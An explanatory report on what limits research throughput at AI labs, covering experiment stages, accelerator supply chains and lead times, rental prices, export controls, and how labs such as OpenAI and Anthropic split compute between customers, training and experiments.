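# How chip supply and research staff limit the pace of research at AI labs

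## What an AI experiment needs and what limits how many a lab can run

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build large AI models. They improve these models mostly by running experiments. A researcher has an idea for improving the training method or data, trains a model with that change, and compares it with a model trained without it. Each experiment needs people, or increasingly AI systems, to design it and write its code. It also needs accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Labs budget their experiments in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. An experiment is informative if its result affects what the lab does next, and a lab's research throughput is the number of informative experiments it completes in a given time.

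This section examines the claim that the supply of chips and research staff limits how many useful experiments a lab can run. Automating the staff's work moves that limit to another stage but does not remove it.

Labs have made versions of this argument themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, says OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may matter more as other limits ease. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says human review could hold up AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude, the company's AI model, writes it. Both companies are describing their own work, largely with internal figures that outsiders cannot check.

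### Why progress depends on trial runs

Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a change to a large model will help. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One listed many ways models could still improve, including numerical precision, network design and data selection, but said each would still take compute to test. Anthropic similarly describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart.

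Another of Forethought's interviewees thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth vastly more than the rest. If so, running more experiments gives a lab more chances at a valuable one, but doubling the number won't necessarily double its progress.

### From idea to decision

Take a researcher who suspects that a language model would get better at mathematics if its training data held more worked proofs.

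Choosing which question an experiment should answer takes people's time but hardly any chips. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and six stressed planning and forming hypotheses. He concluded from their descriptions that this work is quick compared with carrying out the ideas. It requires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting their results.

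Next comes the code. Someone has to collect and clean the proofs, change the program that feeds data to the model, and write a test of mathematical ability. This step also uses people's time, and in 2024 it used far more of it. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a shortcut by which a language model relates only some of the words in a text to one another. Another singled out the errors that produce no error message, only wrong numbers, as much the harder ones to find. (AI now writes a large part of this code, so the proportions have changed since.)

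The finished job then joins a queue for accelerators. Waiting adds only elapsed time, so it is easy to overlook. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at frontier labs and sorts them into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It has no category for waiting because waiting is not a task that anyone performs. Yet one of Forethought's interviewees said that experimentation was already short of compute in 2024 because there was a backlog of jobs.

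Running the experiment takes chips and time, and a lab can use more chips to finish sooner. A budget of 1,120 GPU-hours could be 8 accelerators for 140 hours, nearly six days, or 112 accelerators for 10 hours. In practice, using more accelerators wastes some chip time because they have to exchange more data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers may only need to start the code, but for large experiments they have to distribute the work over many machines and watch for signs of failure. This monitoring involves rules of thumb and repairs during the run.

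Analysis again takes mostly people's time, plus a little computing to score the models. The researcher has to judge whether the model with more proofs did better by more than chance would explain. A bad result could mean that either the idea or the code is wrong. Testing the code also won't catch an experiment that runs properly but turns out to rest on a misguided question, which some of Forethought's interviewees were willing to count as a bug.

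Finally, the researcher uses the result to decide whether to drop the idea, try a different share of proofs, or repeat the test on a larger model. This decision takes little time and no chips, but it depends on every earlier step having worked. OpenAI says that a failure at any part of the process can constrain the entire loop.

### Why labs test a method at several sizes

Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much data takes roughly a hundred times the computing power. A lab can therefore run about a hundred small experiments with the computing power of one large one, so it makes sense to weed out bad ideas and faulty code in small runs first. Forethought's interviewees said that large experiments lose little time to bugs because the code has usually already run at a smaller scale.

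However, small tests can underrate or overrate a method. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models could have abandoned it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly notes that the Transformer's efficiency gains grow with the computing power used in training.

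The opposite error occurred in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Agents running on Claude looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

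So a lab tests a new method on progressively larger models. It checks whether the gain holds, grows or shrinks with size, and only then uses the method in a training run that may last months. The largest tests are near-frontier experiments, at a scale close to that of the largest current models, and there are few ways to run them with much less compute. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in February 2026 that testing new ideas at a big enough scale takes a lot of chips, according to Financial Express' *Supply chain issues ‘a choke point’ for AI development*. He said the shortage of chips and components constrained research "a little bit" but constrained the supply of models to customers "for sure".

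### Experiment, training and inference compute

Experiment compute is the computing power used for trial runs like the one with the proofs. Training compute is used for a model's final training runs. Inference compute is used to run finished models, either for customers or as the lab's own research agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step research tasks with little human input. Some sources also give a wider total, R&D compute, which covers all development work. These figures are hard to compare without knowing what each includes.

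Epoch AI finds that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets than the leading American labs, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, although they can copy some of what others have found.

An accelerator can often do any of these jobs, so the uses compete. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that in January 2026 Hassabis spoke of having to "balance serving with training" now that the models are commercial products. Research agents add to the demand for chips, because a lab that gives them work uses inference compute for its own research. Chan and colleagues propose that labs track how they divide their compute among activities, partly because a shift towards internal inference would be a sign of automation.

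### Many at once, or one after another

Running more experiments at once doesn't give a lab the result of each one any sooner. Suppose a researcher wants to compare twenty training mixtures of proofs and ordinary text, and each run takes five days. With enough accelerators, all twenty can run in parallel and finish in five days. But if the choice of each mixture depends on the previous result, the runs must happen one after another and take a hundred days. More chips would shorten this sequence only if spreading each run across them made it finish faster.

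Most research mixes the two. A lab can run many independent lines of work, each a series of experiments, and when one line stops, its chips can move to another. Something like this happened at OpenAI in August 2026, after the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, on security grounds. OpenAI found that over the following week, the accelerators allocated to reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, but it did not speed up work on Astra.

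Most of Forethought's five interviewees also named elapsed time, specifically the running time of experiments, as the main constraint on research if thinking were abundant. They had to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the mental work. They guessed that AI progress overall would go between 2 and 20 times faster, far less than 900. These guesses can't establish the actual speedup, because the sample was small and recruited through the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviewees said they were very unsure.

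### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the stage whose expansion raises output. If a lab adds capacity at some stage and completes no more experiments than before, that stage was not the bottleneck, however busy the people or machines there may have been. In the simplest model, throughput equals the capacity of the slowest stage:

throughput = the smallest of (experiments staff can prepare, experiments the chips can run, results staff can analyse), each per week

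When inputs combine this strictly, economists call them perfect complements. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, gives the example of left and right shoes: extra left shoes are useless without right ones. His example of the opposite extreme is butter and margarine, where more of one does nearly as well as more of the other.

Chips and researchers can partly substitute for each other. Staff with time to spare can save chip time by stopping hopeless runs early or by finding the smallest model on which a test is still informative. Chips can also save staff time, since a researcher who cannot tell which of fifty settings is best may run all fifty. The degree of substitution has to be measured, and economists usually express it with the CES function, a formula in which one number sets how easily one input replaces another.

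Outsiders also can't easily tell which stage of an experiment is the slow one. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of the company's coding agents, which suggests that preparation had been holding people back. But OpenAI points out that its available compute also grew a great deal over the same period, and the experiment count alone can't separate the two effects.

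### An invented lab

The rule is easier to follow with numbers, so consider a lab that does not exist. It reserves 1,000 accelerators for experiments, and they are available for all 168 hours of the week. Its occupancy, the share of available accelerator time in which a job is assigned to the chip, is 80% when there is always another job waiting. The rest goes to breakdowns, maintenance and gaps between jobs. That gives

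1,000 × 168 × 0.80 = 134,400 GPU-hours a week.

An experiment at this lab takes 1,120 GPU-hours on average. Real experiments vary enormously in size, so the average covers many small tests and a few big ones. The lab's chips provide 134,400 GPU-hours a week, enough for 134,400 ÷ 1,120 = 120 experiments.

The staff can prepare 100 experiments a week. This example assumes for now that they can analyse whatever they prepare, and that all the experiments are equally informative. The lab then completes all 100, and staff are the limit. Those experiments use 112,000 GPU-hours. The other 22,400, enough for 20 more experiments, go unused, and actual occupancy is about 67%.

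If the lab buys another 100 accelerators, its chips can run 132 experiments a week, but it still completes 100. If it instead prepares 10 more experiments a week, by hiring or with better tools, it completes 110. Preparing more experiments keeps raising the number completed until the staff can prepare 120 a week. Beyond that, the chips are the limit, and every further experiment the staff prepare makes the queue longer.

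## Why labs cannot quickly buy more chips

Once the invented lab's staff can prepare more than 120 experiments a week, its 1,000 accelerators are the limit. The lab may well have the money for more, but in 2026 only a small number of factories made accelerators, and they were already working at full capacity. Each accelerator also needs a place in a building with enough electricity. The lead time, which is the wait between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it, can be hours for a few rented chips but is several years for a new chip factory.

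### From the chip factory to the power supply

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators but don't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in factories called fabs, which build up circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity in its two most advanced manufacturing processes, and that Nvidia and Apple dominated the available capacity. AI companies therefore compete for these fabs with each other and with Apple, which needs chips for its phones.

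TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. But the company told investors on 15 October that its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, according to the Korean news report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). TSMC also said that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked whether its customers had the electricity and money to use the chips. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

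Much of the delay comes from the machines inside a fab, which Epoch AI estimated in 2025 take 12 to 18 months to arrive. With installation and fine-tuning, a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, and a new fab takes four to five. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, the building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by October 2026, but TSMC was still installing equipment and planned to start production in the third quarter of 2027.

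A processor chip then needs advanced packaging, which joins it to memory in a single unit. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* gives over 130,000 and 200,000. By either estimate, TSMC plans to expand packaging greatly within a year, much faster than it can add fabs. The wait for packaging equipment is shorter, though it has grown. Tom's Hardware puts it at up to eight months, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) at seven to nine months or more.

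Other companies can take some of the overflow. The research firm DIGITIMES expects two of them, ASE and Amkor, to need 5.5 times as many wafers for this kind of packaging in 2027 as in 2026 (UDN, *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*). But the finished units also need testing, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's current Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation.

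These packages use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A Blackwell accelerator needs eight stacks. In April 2026 an analyst at the research firm Omdia listed memory among the shortages holding back supply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Memory makers need their own fabs and machines, so they can't add much output within a few months either. By November the shortage had eased, at least for Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was facing an "avalanche" of wafers and memory, according to Tangermann's *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (2026).

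Server makers mount the accelerators in machines with networking and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a company buying tens of thousands of accelerators waits about half a year for them. Supply at this stage also eased late in 2026, when several server suppliers offered faster delivery and lower prices to clear their stock, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*.

The servers need a data centre, which typically takes one to two years to build. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, for over 100,000 accelerators, in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion will take four to five years. Some AI companies have also found that they can't rely on announced plans. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who describes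 developers cancelling announced data centres or building them much smaller. Another AI company, Arcee, lost a deal for capacity because its partner's data centre was late.

Finally, the data centre needs power. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in 2025, and a centre with over a million accelerators needs more than 1,000. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI expects two to three years for AI projects, because it assumes strong demand will remove some of the usual obstacles. Omdia's analyst named power and grid connections as limits on supply in 2026, and TSMC sent teams to the United States to check on electricity and data-centre construction.

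These stages combine like the stages of an experiment. More packaging capacity doesn't produce more working accelerators if there is no power to run them, and servers can pile up unsold while companies wait for a data centre.

### How a lab gets capacity

A lab has the most control over accelerators it owns, because it doesn't depend on a company that rents them out and can refuse to share them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for capacity in 2026, and Meta decided to keep its chips for the time being, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. But a lab that buys accelerators has to wait for delivery and find somewhere to put the servers.

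Labs also rent chips from cloud companies. Earlier in the AI boom, they could rent a cluster without committing for years. By October 2026, cloud providers were demanding multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% paid in advance, Hindustan Times reported. Some startups also had to find a guarantor. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, had already raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025. It also began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report from April carried by Hindustan Times.

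Short rentals suit a lab that needs extra chips for a few weeks, but they are the first to become unavailable in a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in early 2026 that no type of GPU was available on demand, because customers kept the capacity they had even after prices rose. In July, Amazon's cloud business raised the price of short-term reservations for its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20%, according to the newsletter ARPU.

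The quickest way to get a large amount of computing capacity may be to rent it from a rival that has already built it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of capacity from Musk's SpaceX, in a deal worth up to $45 billion. Anthropic avoided the wait for fabs, packaging and construction because SpaceX had already gone through it.

A lab with enough money can get more chips by outbidding other customers or moving up a supplier's queue, but this doesn't increase the total supply, so other customers get fewer chips or get them later. Until factories and data centres expand, extra spending by the whole industry mostly raises prices.

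### Why larger clusters take longer

A small expansion can use capacity that already exists, but a very large one requires new buildings, power plants and eventually fabs. Epoch AI set out how the lead time grows with the size of the investment:

| What the expansion requires | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting accelerators | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying accelerators | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
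| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes from these estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It applies the rule to OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

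A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, or fewer than two tenfold steps, so the rule adds less than two years to the lead time of the last expansion. The total delay reaches five years because Epoch AI assumes that investors won't pay for the whole increase at once. They fund one expansion, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the one before, and the delays add up.

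OpenAI's position in late 2026 only partly fits the idea that companies wait for one expansion to pay off before committing to the next. OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was almost a fifth below its internal plan, and it had to shrink its latest funding round, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*. Investors were evidently looking at returns. But OpenAI had already committed to buying about $750 billion of computing capacity by the end of the decade, far more than a company would promise if it always waited for returns.

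Lead times could also shrink. Colossus shows that a determined builder can save more than a year, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI thinks each tenfold increase might add as little as four months to lead times, though it still expects a slowdown.

Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown applies to a lab's total stock of chips. Epoch AI notes that a lab could keep increasing its training compute fivefold each year for another year or two by giving final training runs a larger share of that stock. Research experiments would then get a smaller share of a stock that was growing more slowly.

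### Prices and the signs of a surplus

SemiAnalysis, which tracks the rental market, put the price of an H100, an older Nvidia accelerator still in wide use, at $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that the price had risen 60% over the past year, which would put it at roughly $2.72 if the rise started from the same $1.70. Accelerators normally get cheaper to rent as newer ones come out, so a price increase for an old model is strong evidence of a shortage.

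The invented lab's average experiment uses 1,120 GPU-hours, but at 80% occupancy the lab has to pay for 1,400. The price increase would have raised the rent for one experiment from $2,380 to about $3,800. Another 1,000 accelerators, enough for 120 more experiments a week, would cost about $24 million a year at the new price. If the lab had to sign for three years and pay 30% in advance, it would commit itself to about $71 million and pay $21 million of that before running any of the extra experiments. It would also be betting that chips, rather than staff, would still limit its research in the third year.

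The largest labs were also short of compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in the spring of 2026 that the company was giving up projects because it didn't have enough.

By the end of the year, some companies had more computing capacity than they needed. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews relays its figures, including an estimate from an executive at one company that buys capacity that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. At a fair for trading GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of AI startups that had rented too much. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*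 reported that one well-known startup was reselling capacity even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month.

Both accounts can be true, because a shortage can itself leave chips idle by pushing companies to reserve them early and for too long. The Wall Street Journal found in October that some companies were signing for more capacity than they needed because they feared not getting any later. Others had overestimated demand for their products. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company with a long contract keeps paying when its training pauses.

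Some companies may be short of chips only because other companies hold the chips they need. According to World Journal, TechCrunch leaned toward this explanation in December because several price indexes had stayed fairly steady. But those indexes mostly cover small specialist clouds and leave out much of the market. Two measures of customers' spending on AI had also stalled, so weaker demand may be part of the explanation.

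Cluster size also matters. SemiAnalysis found that rents for two of Nvidia's newest products fell 10% in November, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising significantly for large clusters with fast connections between the chips. SpaceX rents out such clusters, so he has an interest in saying this, but it's plausible because a thousand scattered servers can't do the work of one well-connected cluster. If he is right, the surplus helps a lab with small tests, such as the invented lab's average experiment on 8 or 112 accelerators, but not much with near-frontier experiments.

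Not every small buyer benefited. In India, customers renewing one-year H100 contracts in December faced price increases of 50% to 70%, according to an executive at Neysa, a cloud company that sells these contracts, quoted in Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. Reports about Anthropic conflict. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from the end of November, says the company is handing back chips, while World Journal says it is taking over SpaceX's spare ones.

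On the whole, the companies with chips to spare were startups that had signed long contracts before they knew what they would need. Those still short were companies that wanted a large connected cluster soon, and smaller customers whose old, cheap contracts were running out. TSMC's confidence in October is consistent with this, because its customers order for data centres they expect to open in a year or two, whereas the rental market trades chips that are already running.

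### Export controls as a test

American export controls restrict which accelerators Chinese labs can buy, regardless of how much money they have. These labs are therefore a useful test of how much chips matter to a lab that already has capable researchers.

Leading figures at these labs have said that the chip shortage holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while his own team was stretched thin because serving customers used up most of its resources. Both men had an obvious reason to blame chips for any gap with American labs, and their remarks don't show how many more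 experiments they would have run with more chips. Still, the remarks are consistent with the backlog of jobs that one of Forethought's interviewees described.

US export controls on chips have changed repeatedly. According to CNN's *Lies, spies and sex are just one part of the Nvidia story*, Nvidia designed a weaker chip it could legally sell in China, and in 2025 the Trump administration restricted it too. Nvidia said its Chinese business then fell to "zero". By early 2026 the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, a more powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell. Blackwell chips still required an export licence in November. In early December Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, reported that Congress was moving to use a defence bill to ban their sale to China.

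Some restricted chips reach China anyway. CNN reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including the founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of servers. In November, Protos' *Bitcoin falls below $60,000 after Nvidia chips found in China* cited a Bloomberg report of Blackwell servers in a Chinese data centre. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips remotely, in data centres across Southeast Asia, but by late November this route was closing as well, according to Parekh.

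Chinese labs have had fewer AI chips than they wanted, but probably more than the export rules alone would suggest. Their progress is poor evidence that good researchers can do without chips, because outsiders don't know how many chips the labs used.

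## How a lab divides its chips between customers, training and experiments

Justin Lin complained that customers used up most of his team's resources at Alibaba. American labs can buy better accelerators, but they have the same problem. Their researchers can only use the chips left after the company has served its customers and set some aside for large training runs, so researchers at a company with many chips may still have to wait for them.

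Google rents some of its TPUs to rivals such as Anthropic. Yet its own AI researchers have to queue for them, according to *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times.

### OpenAI's compute spending in 2024

Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI made one of the few estimates, for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI owned very little hardware that year, so its cloud bills covered nearly all the compute it used. The figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was only part of that bill, because OpenAI was spreading the cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings 2024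 spending to $2 billion for research compute and $6.8 billion for all compute.

Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute and estimated how much of it went to final training runs. It counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly April 2024 and March 2025, since a model usually comes out some months after its training.

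GPT-4.5 was a large part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 accelerators for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, because all three estimates would have to be off in the same direction to reach either end. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated how many calculations the training took and converted that into a cost.

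The final training runs cost about $500 million in total. By this estimate, OpenAI spent roughly a quarter of its compute budget on serving customers, 7% on final training runs and the remaining two-thirds on other R&D.

That two-thirds also includes work other than experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also published by Epoch AI, note that before a final run labs also generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, and train models they never release. If OpenAI trained a large model in 2024 and didn't release it, the two-thirds includes that cost. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so their share of the computation was probably lower than their share of the spending.

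Epoch AI's main finding doesn't depend much on its assumptions. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years instead of two, the research bill would be $3 billion, and final runs would make up about 8% of R&D compute instead of 10%. The investor documents are a larger source of doubt, because they used projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI found the total plausible given OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its heavy losses. The figure for serving customers is probably too low for OpenAI's models as a whole, because Microsoft also runs them in its own products and presumably pays for that separately.

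A training run that uses a small share of a lab's compute for the year can occupy a large share of its chips while it lasts. If a final run uses 10% of the year's R&D compute but takes only three months, it needs 40% of the R&D chips during those months. The lab then has to shrink or delay the experiments it had planned for that period.

### What company filings add

MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with their own estimates of the companies' final training runs. The final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI.

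Companies that can copy the leading labs' findings can skip some experiments, so training might take a higher share of their spending. This holds for MiniMax but not for Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

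The largest disclosure came in October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

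Customers accounted for no more than 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with up to 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown 14-fold. So a lab can gain customers very quickly and still devote a larger share of its compute to R&D.

But these figures don't show how much Anthropic's researchers gained. The $5.93 billion includes final training runs and the chips that run Claude for Anthropic's own staff, and some of those chips power research agents. Spending in this category grew about fivefold in a year, but spending on trial runs may have grown faster or slower. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats all its chips as one pool and hasn't said how it divides them among these uses.

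At OpenAI, the cost of serving customers grew slightly faster than R&D spending in 2025. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's cost of revenue, most of which is probably inference, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, or 2.8 times. R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, or 2.5 times. The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* gives about the same R&D figure, citing the Financial Times. Reported R&D spending normally includes salaries, so these totals cover more than compute. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of the $19.18 billion to Microsoft, one of its cloud providers, which is not far from the roughly $9 billion of R&D compute that Epoch AI had cited as the projection for 2025.

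The sources count different things as R&D compute:

| Lab and period | R&D compute | What the figure includes | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | Everything OpenAI listed as training or research | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Cloud services for R&D | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Rented computing only, without Z.ai's own hardware | 12.3% |
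| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude | not disclosed |

### Customers pay for the next chips

If a lab stopped serving customers and gave the chips it used for them to its researchers, it could do more research this month, but it would have trouble paying for next year's chips. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. After the cost of serving them, fees to the companies that resell Claude, and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66%, or $10.8 billion. That was more than enough to cover its R&D compute, although other costs left it with an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

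Anthropic will need many more customers to pay for the chips it has on order. Tom's Hardware puts the total for Anthropic's contracts at roughly $800 billion through 2036. The five largest would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026.

However, customers also choose a lab for the quality of its models, which depends on experiments the lab ran months or years before. A lab that uses too many of its chips to serve customers will eventually be selling them an outdated model.

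The lab can't simply buy enough chips for both uses when demand rises. As Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains, labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want. They lose money if they buy too much and may lose customers if they buy too little. Anthropic buys 12 to 18 months ahead and can add short-term capacity when it runs out, but at a higher price. So in any given month, most of the chips for an unexpected rise in demand have to come from training or research.

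A growing lab can end up with fewer chips for experiments. Suppose a lab has 4,000 accelerators and reserves 1,000 of them for experiments. Over the next year it buys 2,000 more, but its customers' needs double and its next model takes 50% more training compute.

| Accelerators for | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Final training runs | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| Experiments | 1,000 | 750 |
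| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The lab bought 2,000 accelerators, which gave it 50% more than before, but customers and training need an additional 2,250, so it takes the other 250 from experiments. That leaves 750 for experiments, enough to run 90 a week at 80% occupancy, down from 120. The lab's staff can prepare 100 experiments a week, so its research is now limited by chips, whereas before it was limited by staff.

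Because experiments get whatever is left over, they are also very sensitive to forecast errors. If customers need 10% more than the lab expected, serving them takes another 300 accelerators, which is 40% of what the experiments had.

The lab could instead make customers wait, as Anthropic did to some extent. Axios reported in April 2026 that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because capacity hadn't kept up with demand. Yet most of Anthropic's compute spending in that half-year went to R&D. Zvi Mowshowitz offers a possible reason in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and notes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company that believes this has a commercial reason to keep compute for research even when customers are short of it.

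Research can also free chips by reducing the number needed to run models. If the invented lab could serve each customer with a quarter fewer chips, the doubled demand would take 2,250 accelerators instead of 3,000. That would leave 1,500 for experiments, twice as many as in the table. Real labs find such savings. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, though part of that reduction came from a lower price.

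### From credits to priorities at Google

Google has tried two ways of dividing chips among its researchers. At Google Brain, one of its two AI labs until 2023, each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market. The price rose and fell with demand, according to former researchers Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie. Researchers pooled their credits when they needed more chips than they could buy alone, and used a teammate's credits while the teammate was asleep or on holiday.

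This kind of market lets people try ideas that their managers wouldn't have picked. It worked while models were small enough for a researcher to do meaningful work with a modest number of chips. But a very large model needs far more chips than a few colleagues can pool, so someone has to decide that it matters more than many smaller projects.

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, Google invested in large language models and merged Brain with DeepMind, a London lab that had always been run more from the top. The resulting Gemini models now have priority. Google still keeps a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but Dai told Bloomberg that the pool is tight whenever the company is training a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one such training run, and some people gave up their projects as a result.

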